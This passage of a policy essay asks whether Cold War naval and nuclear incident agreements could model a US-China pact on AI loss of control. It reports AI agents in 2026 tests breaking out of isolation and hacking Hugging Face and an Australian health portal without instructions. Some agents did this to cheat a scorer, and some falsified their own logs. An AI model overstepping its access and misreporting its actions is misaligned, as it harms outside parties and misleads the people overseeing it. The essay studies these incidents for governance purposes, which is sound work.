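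A harder case followed within months, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007, near Sakhalin Island on 1 September 1983 and Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese recovery work. Winkler, in *Trust Began with a Lie*, quotes the American Pacific Fleet commander's summary of the complaint: "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out". The Soviet ships stopped. At the next review, in May 1984, the American delegates found the Soviet delegates open about what had happened and anxious to repair the damage. The agreement did not prevent the harassment, but it gave the Americans an accepted way to get it stopped.

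Politics sometimes disrupted the meetings. The 1985 review was late, and in later decades there were gaps of several years between meetings, but Russian and American officers still met in Moscow in June 2016 and in Newport in July 2017. The meetings did not stop Russian pilots from flying dangerously close to American ships and planes. Two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic in April 2016, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea.

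### Why it lasted

Winkler thinks the agreement lasted mainly because naval officers ran it. According to McKinney, he considers the annual reviews and the use of attachés instead of diplomats essential to its durability. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, Winkler concludes that this channel did more than conventional diplomacy to change the two navies' behaviour. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of Flight 007, it was the only direct contact between the two countries' armed forces, which gave both sides another reason to keep it open.

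The officers also got to know one another. Before the first review, in Washington in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his team not to look for secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. An airline then lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel falsely told him that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev thought this was remarkably honest and praised Weinel's candour for the rest of the visit.

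Complaints could also stay out of the newspapers. In 1967 the State Department's protests over the Walker had become a heated subject in Congress, and a leading member had raised the idea of opening fire. An officer who hears a complaint from another officer in a closed meeting can admit a mistake without publicly embarrassing his government, and Winkler records that Soviet delegates did admit faults. But privacy also leaves outsiders with little evidence of how well the agreement worked, which may be why one loosely sourced figure is repeated so often.

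Both navies also faced the same danger. Rear Admiral Robert Hilton, who took part in the reviews, wrote that neither country wanted careless officers to damage its valuable ships, or an incident to grow into a confrontation between governments. A dangerous manoeuvre also puts the crew carrying it out at risk. The bomber crew that flew too low near the Essex were killed by their own manoeuvre, without any American response. This comes close to Stein's standard for a self-enforcing rule, in which a party that breaks the rule suffers at once from its own act. Not every provision fits that standard, since a sailor can shine a searchlight at another ship's bridge from a safe distance.

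Finally, the agreement was easy to keep, and the Soviet Navy valued having it. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of several American delegations, recalled that the Americans saw a technical agreement, while the Soviet Navy saw something that set it apart from the other Soviet services. That distinction may explain the Soviet efforts to make amends in 1984 just as well as fear of collisions does. Pedrozo adds that both countries had fleets operating around the world and so shared an interest in freedom of navigation. He opposes a similar agreement with China, citing the lack of such a shared interest.

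These explanations rest heavily on American memories. McKinney complains that Winkler seems to have consulted nearly everyone who mattered on the American side but used almost no Russian sources. We therefore know much more about what American officers believed their Soviet counterparts wanted than about what Soviet officials told one another.

### Zhang Yuan's dissent

Zhang Yuan, a historian at Wuhan University who has studied the American records of the negotiations, doubts that shared danger was the main motive. According to *Beyond Competition*, the Wilson Center's summary of his talk, he accepts that both governments wanted fewer incidents but thinks each cared more about reducing them in a way that suited its other strategic and tactical aims. In his view, the agreement only changed the form of their confrontation and did not ease the tension between them.

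The documents support him on motives. In the study ordered before the first round of talks and in Sonnenfeldt's memo after it, officials weighed safety against intelligence. The Americans then kept fixed distances and submarines out of the agreement. On the Soviet side, three of the five motives Winkler gives concern shipping and prestige.

Zhang's point about the form of confrontation fits what happened in the Black Sea. From 1979 the United States sent warships to challenge coastal claims that it considered excessive. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea, claiming the right of "innocent passage", under which foreign ships may cross such waters peacefully. Two Soviet warships rammed them. The agreement didn't apply because the ships were not on the high seas.

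Even so, the officers who ran the agreement helped settle the quarrel. At that summer's review, a Soviet admiral called the American missions needlessly provocative. Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American side, agreed and advised his superiors to back off. At a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989, the Soviet Union accepted the right of innocent passage, and the United States indicated that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right so provocatively.

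Zhang's complaint that tension remained is a weaker criticism, because the agreement was never meant to end the rivalry. According to the US Navy manual, it was meant to reduce unintended serious confrontations, make operations safer and avoid a break in diplomatic relations. An agreement can achieve these aims while both sides keep competing. Zhang's finding about motives matters more to anyone who wants to copy the agreement, because it means two governments can reach a working safety agreement without putting safety first.

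### A mixed pact

In Stein's terms, some of the agreement is pure coordination. When two ships meet, both captains need to know who gives way, and a captain who signals that he is towing equipment wants the other to understand him. Neither gains by secretly using a different code. Advance warning of a dangerous exercise is mostly coordination too, although a navy may sometimes prefer to keep its plans secret.

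The bans on mock attacks and on crowding carriers belong to the harder class, collaboration, in which each side would like to keep harassing while the other stops. In his Naval History and Heritage Command paper, Winkler explains that the Soviet Union used harassment to impress countries outside both blocs, press Western fleets to leave regions such as the eastern Mediterranean, and show its anger at foreign ships near its coasts. The 1972 agreement had what Stein thought such pacts need. It listed forbidden acts, the targeted crew could see a breach for themselves, and complaints went to the attachés and the annual review.

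The agreement worked without penalties because a navy gained little from a mock attack, and a navy that kept making them could expect the other to resume its own. Where more was at stake, the negotiators avoided the subject or settled for vague wording, as they did with submarines, fixed distances and the size of the fleets. The agreement also didn't cover territorial waters, where Soviet captains deliberately rammed American ships even though both countries still had the same reasons to fear an accidental war.

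## Does the comparison with ships hold for AI systems?

The comparison fits how naval officers ran the 1972 agreement better than it fits the danger they faced. Their rules covered meetings between two navies on the open sea, whereas an AI system would escape control inside one country, probably on a company's computers. The rival government might not know about it until the damage spread.

Officials and scholars have tried to apply the model to American and Chinese ships, hackers and military drones. The difficulties they had show what the original model depended on.

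### The US–China naval agreements

On 19 January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Winkler, who advised the American delegation, writes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that it took over many provisions from the 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union, including annual closed-door consultations. The Americans kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase recalled the Cold War. The negotiators also left out the special signals that American and Soviet captains used to tell each other what they were doing.

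Later agreements filled that gap. Pacific navies worked out a common code of signals, and 21 of them reconfirmed it at Qingdao in April 2014. That November the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum that drew on the code and repeated the 1972 language against simulated attacks. Ten months later the two countries added rules for encounters between aircraft. On paper, their forces then had nearly all the arrangements that the Cold War navies had.

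Dangerous encounters continued anyway. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and China held the American crew for eleven days, as Pedrozo recounts. In 2023 another Chinese fighter flew very close to an American B-52 bomber.

Winkler gives four reasons why similar rules worked less well. One is that China and the United States disagree about rights in the waters up to 200 miles from a coast. The law of the sea gives the coastal state rights over fish and other resources there. China argues that its rights go further, while the United States treats the waters as international. American officers wanted to discuss the safety of crews, but China also wanted foreign forces to stay away, so the delegations did not address each other's concerns.

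Publicity may also make officers less willing to admit faults. In the Cold War, the US Navy stamped papers for the annual reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", and at one review a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said he would be punished. Today a commander is more likely to hear of an alleged offence through social media, and Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would admit to bad flying once it had become public that way.

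The 1972 agreement also carried more political weight than the accords with China, which only the defence ministries signed. Warner signed the 1972 agreement for the president and Gorshkov for the Soviet premier. China's leaders have repeatedly ordered their defence ministry to break off military contacts, usually over US actions on Taiwan.

Finally, Chinese crews may be acting on orders. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to command American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he believed they had "been directed to be more aggressive" in the hope that foreign forces would leave. This is his reading of Chinese intentions, and Winkler offers no Chinese evidence for it. If Paparo is right, this reason matters most, because a safety rule that can correct a careless pilot cannot correct one who is following orders.

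The positions of the United States and China are also less alike than those of the United States and the Soviet Union were in the Cold War. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, points out that American and Soviet forces met all over the world, while most of the worrying US–China encounters take place near China or territory it claims. A rule against crowding other ships protected both navies in the Cold War, but off the Chinese coast it mainly protects American ships.

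Some of this trouble could recur with AI. If one government saw an AI system that helps to build its successor as ordinary research and the other saw it as a red-line crossing, their officials would talk past each other too. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article on the September 2026 talks, the two governments had not settled who decides which incidents are serious enough to report through their new incident channel. But while a government might order its pilots to crowd a foreign bomber, it has no reason to order a loss of control, though it might order the risky work that leads to one.

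### The debate over cyberspace

In September 2020 President Putin offered the United States an agreement on incidents in cyberspace modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Western commentators mostly dismissed the offer. In *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace*, Bahney, Reiber and colleagues (2021) debated whether the model could work there.

Benjamin Bahney, Jonathan Reiber and Brandon Williams argued against a similar agreement for cyberspace. The 1972 agreement came out of a thaw between the superpowers, whereas in 2021 the major powers were abandoning treaties. Cyberspace also has no agreed equivalent of the high seas, since a hacker is always on somebody's network in some country's territory. Two intruders who met on the same network would be unlikely to do the kind of harm that colliding warships do. Above all, the three thought the main problem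 was deliberate hostility, such as theft of commercial secrets, interference in elections and Russia's tolerance of criminal gangs, which rules against collisions do not address.

Alexander Klimburg, who directed the secretariat of an international commission on cyberspace, argued for the idea. He went through the 1972 agreement article by article and looked for equivalents:

| The 1972 agreement | Klimburg's version for cyberspace |
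|---|---|
| Defines ships, aircraft and formations | Names forbidden effects, such as interference with a service, and avoids defining a cyber weapon |
| Commits captains to the international collision rules | Commits governments to eleven norms of state conduct that the UN General Assembly has endorsed |
| Bans simulated attacks | Bans planting files in a power grid that can only look like preparation for an attack |
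| Bans shining lights on a ship's bridge | Bans excessive scanning of another country's networks |
| Bans surveillance that forces a ship into a dangerous manoeuvre | Bans spying so damaging that, for example, a foreign ministry has to disconnect from the internet |
| Restricts aircraft near ships | Protects undersea cables and satellite links |

He also borrowed an idea from a later US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, which let the two sides mark out areas for special caution. In cyberspace, these might include the networks that control nuclear weapons.

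Klimburg's exercise shows that negotiators can write rules about effects without agreeing on what a weapon is. That would help with AI, because a ban on interfering with nuclear command networks makes sense whether the interference comes from a person or an AI system. But several of his bans would prohibit governments' deliberate spying and signalling, and he conceded that the idea would work only if governments thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. His opponents have the stronger argument on that point.

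Their claim that accidents in cyberspace are unlikely has held up less well, because they were thinking of human operators. The agents that attacked real targets during the AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026 did so without permission. AI agents can therefore cause harm by accident, which makes cyberspace more like the sea in the 1960s. But the harm still occurs on private networks, not in open water where two navies meet.

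### Proposals for military AI

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security. They were thinking mainly of drones and crewless ships in disputed areas. A human pilot can follow an order such as "defend our claim, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous craft follows its program even when its commander would no longer want it to.

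The proposed agreement would set rules for how drones behave near foreign forces, and could include notice of deployments and a military hotline. It would regulate behaviour because foreign forces can watch a drone but cannot inspect its software.

Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules that countries would hurt themselves by breaking. An army that kills prisoners, for instance, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. They suggested that each country might announce that its autonomous craft will never fire first but will fire back. As a warning, they cited the First World War, when submarine crews stopped following the old rules for capturing ships because the rules required submarines to surface, where they were easy to attack.

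Kahn (2023) made a similar proposal in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* and stressed that governments have no protocol for avoiding an unwanted conflict after an accident.

*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) found that the existing agreements leave out crewless craft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it. According to Shugart, a former submarine officer, these actions would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. He proposes, among other remedies, a way for one side to tell the other that a craft has "gone rogue" and that nobody controls it any longer. Of the proposals for drones, this one comes closest to a rule about loss of control.

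Shugart tested his ideas in a tabletop exercise. The news site Breaking Defense reported that the experts who took part thought the United States and its allies should adopt the safety rules even if China rejected or broke them. If they are right, these rules are precautions that a government would take whatever its rival did.

Shugart does not expect such rules to stop a government that wants to escalate. In the full report behind his article, *Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024), he cites the border between India and China, where agreements limited the weapons that troops could carry. Soldiers still killed one another there in 2020, but with fists and clubs instead of guns.

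All these proposals concern machines that physically encounter foreign forces, but AI used in an office can also cause an international incident. Huxiu relays a CNN report that in spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst rejected the chatbot's report. The Pentagon declined to comment. People kept control throughout, but no rule about drones would have prevented the error.

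### How loss of control differs

Two captains share the risk of a collision, and either can usually prevent it by turning away. A government has no equivalent option when an AI system escapes from a foreign laboratory. It can strengthen its own networks, but the laboratory made the most important decisions earlier, when it chose which system to build, how to test it and what to connect it to.

Companies also run most AI systems, whereas Warner and Gorshkov could give orders to the captains who had to obey their rules. Pedrozo reports that between 2005 and 2009 most Chinese interference with American ships and aircraft came from two civilian agencies that did not report to the defence ministry. In March 2009 two commercial cargo ships, which a pact between navies would not have covered, tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing. They then stopped in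 front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop.

AI laboratories would also fall outside a pact between armed forces. They might be harder to control than the cargo ships, which were acting for the Chinese government, because a company can take risks without its government knowing.

Treaties on civilian transport offer a better model here. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea sets uniform standards for building, equipping and operating merchant ships. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists it as a precedent, along with the treaty that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization. But inspectors know how to check a ship's hull and lifeboats, while nobody yet has an equally dependable test of whether people will be able to keep control of an AI system.

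A complete loss of control over an AI system might also be irreversible, leaving no chance to correct the mistake. None of the close passes and collisions between ships before 1972 had started a war, and the negotiators could list the acts to forbid because crews had already committed them. The annual review relied on the same slow learning, since a complaint about one year's behaviour could improve the next year's.

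AI does produce smaller incidents. Huxiu cites the British think tank CLTR, which counted 1,664 "loss of control" incidents by August 2026, 306 of them in July. The examples include agents that attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but also forged user messages, so the count uses a much looser definition than most red-line proposals. Governments can still learn from mild incidents which behaviour to forbid and which safeguards fail.

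Past incidents are a poorer guide to what a more capable AI system will do. The destroyers of 1972 were much like those that collided in 1967, whereas AI developers release more capable models every few months. A period without incidents would also prove little. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats an absence of incidents under a pact restricting AI development as only weak evidence that governments could safely relax the limits. Systems that behave well under restrictions may not be typical of those that developers would build without them.

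So the parties to a pact on loss of control would have to take precautions before running a system, instead of waiting for complaints, and report near misses as well as disasters.

### A nearer precedent: the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement

On 30 September 1971, eight months before the naval agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a pact in Washington about each side's own accidents. It took effect the same day. The introduction to the U.S. Department of State's text of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* describes the fear behind the pact, that even with elaborate precautions, a malfunction, a human error, a misread incident or an unauthorised act might set off a nuclear war.

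Under Article 1, each side promises to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, "as it deems necessary". Under Article 2, each must tell the other "immediately" about any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves "a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon" and "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". The side that owns the weapon must also immediately make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it without causing damage.

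To prevent misunderstanding, other articles require each side to report unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of war between the two countries. Each side must also give advance notice of missile launches that go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline between the two capitals. The agreement has no end date, no inspections and no penalties.

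This agreement fits loss of control better than the naval rules do, because it deals with events that the responsible government did not want and may not understand. Since it covers the "unexplained", a government under a similar rule for AI would have to send a warning when its system behaved strangely, even before it knew the cause. Article 1 resembles Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", in which each government makes its own systems safer in its own way. The two governments also acted without waiting to learn from an accidental nuclear war what they should forbid.

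The provisions on warning systems would also be useful because, as Xiao points out, a malfunction could look like an attack. In September 2026 American and Chinese security experts gave the example of an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. According to Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, the other government could have only minutes to judge what had happened. A quick message that nobody had ordered the interference would be valuable, if the other side believed it.

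The comparison is still imperfect in several ways. Governments own nuclear weapons and know how many they have, while a company may not notice that its AI system has copied itself. A possible detonation is also a clearer trigger for a warning than an AI system's suspicious behaviour. And the 1971 duty applies only where there is a risk of nuclear war, whereas an escaped AI system might do great damage in another country without making war more likely.

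The duty to render the weapon harmless raises a harder problem, because it assumes that the owner can still do so. Once people have lost control of an AI system, its developer cannot simply shut it down, and a warning could then only help the other country protect itself. An AI version of the rule would have to require notice earlier, for instance when a system first tries to copy itself outside its permitted machines. The developer may still have the system under control at that point, so it has more reason to keep quiet.

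*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the 1971 agreement. It would cover advanced civilian models as well as military systems, and might require notice of large training runs, which Ruhl compares to notice of missile launches. But a missile flying towards a rival is visible and alarming, so a government loses little by announcing it, whereas a training run is a commercial and strategic secret. Governments would probably be more willing to accept a duty to report accidents than one to report training runs.

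Ruhl also admits that a hotline is useless if nobody answers. Chinese officials ignored crisis lines in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident avoids one of these difficulties. It requires governments to give immediate notice of a nuclear accident that may expose people in other countries to dangerous radiation. This duty depends on possible harm abroad rather than the risk of war, so it suits an escaped AI system better.

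None of these nuclear agreements contains anything like a red line. The 1971 agreement left every weapon in place and let each side judge its own precautions. It is a good model for reporting and containing an accident, but governments that wanted to ban certain AI systems would need a different model.

### What carries over

Three features of the 1972 agreement would suit a pact on loss of control:

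- A professional channel. People who understand the systems should talk to each other regularly, before any crisis. American and Russian staff at the nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange treaty notices, test their line with human contact every two hours, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. By contrast, Washington and Moscow used their 2013 cyber hotline only once, in 2016, and to little effect. Klimburg thinks such a line can be a dead end without regular contact at lower levels.
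- Private review, so that officials can admit a failed safeguard.
- Narrow scope. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the 1998 naval agreement as a model for talks on AI. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. The 1998 agreement also shows that talks can continue without ending the incidents.

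Other features do not carry over:

- Two parties at the scene. A rival government cannot steer clear of an accident in a foreign laboratory.
- Direct command. Governments would have to bind companies through domestic law.
- Learning from repeated accidents. The worst failure might allow no second attempt.
- An accepted rulebook. The 1972 negotiators could build on international collision rules, and governments have no comparable rules for keeping AI systems under control.

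## Would a loss of control in one country harm the others?

A government has a self-interested reason to keep a safety agreement only if it expects an accident in the other country to harm it too. At sea this was obvious, because a collision damages both ships. For AI, this reason depends on three claims that people often conflate: that a loss of control could become a disaster, that the damage would spread abroad, and that governments believe both. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 provided evidence on the first two.

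### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models' ability to break into software. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining records of about 1,300 agent runs.

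OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data along with credentials for the firm's messaging platform. Over the following week, agents turned back to OpenAI's own networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

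Nobody told the agents to do any of this. They were stuck on test problems, many of which may have had no solution, and most of those that gave a reason for joining wrote that they wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They also wrote that the attack was outside their task. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for several hours still quickly joined in. The check they hoped to defeat did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

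Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions, and the investigators found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, describes these as easily noticed tests and adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were trying to deceive an automated scorer, but anyone who used the same records to oversee the agents would have read the false entries too.

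The incident fell well short of the stricter definitions of loss of control. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July. OpenAI reported no surviving copy of the model outside its systems. Most of the reassurance about damage comes from OpenAI, though, because the investigators had agreed not to examine the extent of the breach. The company was also slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet.

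OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". One of the investigators wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get.

### The Australian portal

Hugging Face is an American company with French founders, so the attack on it shows damage spreading between companies more clearly than between countries. A case from the previous month is better evidence about whether damage crosses borders.

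Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute and turned to a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data.

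OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of agent runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for nine days.

The damage was small. Officials said the agent had reached no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive". He was more worried about how it had happened, and told reporters, "It wasn't asked to." ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken far too long. Albanese announced an inquiry into possible criminal charges and into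 why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. Ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed their officials on 22 September, three months after the intrusion.

Other cases point the same way. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the agents had turned the wiki into a message board and that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks. The 19 unauthorised actions in the AI Security Institute's July tests took place in a British government laboratory, but the models were American. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI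 incidents*, it rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to find or disclose them.

Agents that nobody had ordered to attack have already reached foreign systems, including a government's. That government learned of it twelve weeks later from a private company. In June, neither OpenAI nor the US government was under a duty to warn like the one in the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

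None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and nobody can use them to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. Expert estimates range from well under 1 percent to more than 10 percent, partly because the experts were answering different questions.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group of respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI systems, gave a median of 10 percent. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording evidently affected the answers a good deal.

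In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with strong records on ordinary forecasting questions, gave about 0.4 percent. Both forecasts are old for this field and predate the agents of 2026.

More recent warnings from inside the industry are starker. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction above 10 percent within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. This is the judgement of one person whose job is to study the danger. It also concerns extinction, and people could survive a disastrous loss of control, so the chance of a serious loss of control must be higher than the chance of extinction through it. Even the low figures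 might make a government careful, depending on what it stood to gain by taking the risk.

Sceptics mostly question how a disaster would come about. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations hand over important decisions gradually, trusting a system with major roles only after it has proved itself in minor ones, so an unreliable system would be dropped long before it could do great harm. The July attack counts against this argument, since the agents took access that nobody had given them.

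But the same attack gives the sceptics some support. OpenAI had run the tests without many of the safeguards it puts around its public products. When it later repeated the test, it found that the instructions and controls that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own results, obtained after it knew what to look for. If they hold up, ordinary engineering could have prevented this incident, and the remaining danger is that developers will leave the safeguards off, or that a more capable system will get past them.

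The agents also got in each other's way when they conspired, and some refused to take part. But later agents may cooperate better, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

### Would the harm be shared equally?

Suppose the danger is real. A government might still think that the other side would bear most of the cost.

The aftermath of the July attack shows how an accident at one laboratory could help its rivals. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it said caused significant delays. A rival laboratory lost nothing by this and gained time. If most accidents are like that one, a government that wants its own companies to win has little selfish reason to prevent them elsewhere, and might privately welcome them.

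At the other extreme, there is no reason to expect a system that could keep itself running, spread between networks and resist removal to stay within one country. Such a system is the strongest case for a shared danger, but the evidence for it is the weakest because it consists of arguments about systems that nobody has yet seen escape. The 2026 incidents lie in between. They show that an agent can easily reach another country, but not whether it could do serious damage there.

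The country with the most capable systems would probably have the first serious accident, and its own companies and networks would be the nearest targets. On that view, American laboratories endanger the United States most. But the incidents also leave other countries bearing some of the risk from American AI without any say over it. For China, a rule that slowed American laboratories would reduce that risk and also help Chinese companies catch up, so an American official could reasonably wonder which benefit Beijing wanted.

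This inequality may not last. If other countries' models soon match the ones that attacked Hugging Face, the United States will also have to worry about accidents abroad. The two sides don't need equal interests to reach an agreement, and the U.S. and Soviet navies did not have them in 1972. But each side must face some loss that it would make concessions to avoid.

Between nuclear rivals, even a minor accident could cause such a loss. Australia, an American ally, learned what the agent had done because OpenAI told it. If a Chinese ministry had found an American system inside its computers and received no warning or explanation for twelve weeks, it would have had good reason to assume espionage. Xiao's warning that a malfunction could look like an attack applies even when the malfunction does little harm, because the damage would come from the response, and both countries would suffer it.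 This is the strongest reason to call the danger mutual, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of extinction risk. It supports a duty to warn and explain more directly than it supports a ban on certain systems.

### What Chinese officials and experts believe

Official Chinese texts have treated loss of control as a real possibility since at least September 2024, when a national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Its list of future risks included AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself and tries to take control from people. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its basic principles.

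Chinese officials may have been less convinced of the danger than their documents suggest. According to one second-hand report, they treated loss of control as a theoretical matter in 2024. The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva that May, but the public accounts are too general to test the report. The Chinese statement recognised that AI "also poses risks", as SecurityWeek reported, and objected to American technology restrictions. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the statement, saw very limited consensus and no concrete result. The framework placed the danger in the future, so it could well have seemed theoretical to diplomats whose immediate grievance was the supply of chips.

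By May 2026 Chinese specialists were writing more concretely about loss of control. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the newsletter aisafetychina collected views published around President Trump's visit to Beijing. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University named loss of control over AI agents among the cross-border risks that the two countries should assess together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed it among a few subjects suitable for cooperation, but warned that China would not accept rules defined by the United States alone. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, argued that a loss of control could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It cited the international expert review that Bengio led, and described Anthropic's Mythos model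 as a sign of how fast abilities were advancing.

These writers do not speak for the government, and a newsletter about AI safety will tend to pick out people who take safety seriously. Still, just before the summit the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, described AI safety risks as "increasingly apparent" and called them a shared challenge for the two countries. Before the same meeting, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged both sides to "check brakes before setting off". None of this proves that Chinese leaders would slow their own laboratories, since the country that is behind loses little by talking about shared danger.

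### What American officials believe

American statements are harder to reconcile with one another. The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 focused on winning the race with China and on misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, though it also called for research into controlling AI systems. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the planned talks with China were a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors. That is a different aim from preventing an accident in a government's own laboratories. Yet Kelly and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* profile of Bessent that described a standing effort inside the administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems.

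President Trump was blunter. In September 2026, after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reported that days earlier he had said his priority was to stay ahead of China. By mid-September he was calling the fears a "hoax", and Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he thought the only guardrails necessary were a smart president and the United States itself.

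Others in Washington disagreed. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that American lawmakers, laboratory staff and the European Union had all called for limits in the same week. American officials were preparing to discuss AI with China before President Xi's visit on 24 September. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an Economist article reprinted by ChinaTechNews, listed AI models "going rogue" among the risks on which people had hoped for a new consensus. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments were discussing the precautions that Trump was rejecting in public.

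Trump's remarks don't settle what his government would do, since someone can dismiss predictions of human extinction and still want to prevent a serious accident. But they make it harder for Beijing to count on American caution, because a Chinese official who took him at his word would conclude that the United States did not fear such an accident. Americans have doubts about China too, and each country saw the other as the problem, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

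Washington can also have reasons to talk besides fear of losing control. Several former US officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Someone who did not believe loss of control was a real risk could accept that argument and send a delegation, with no intention of holding back American laboratories.

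## When does a state gain more from restraint than from crossing the line?

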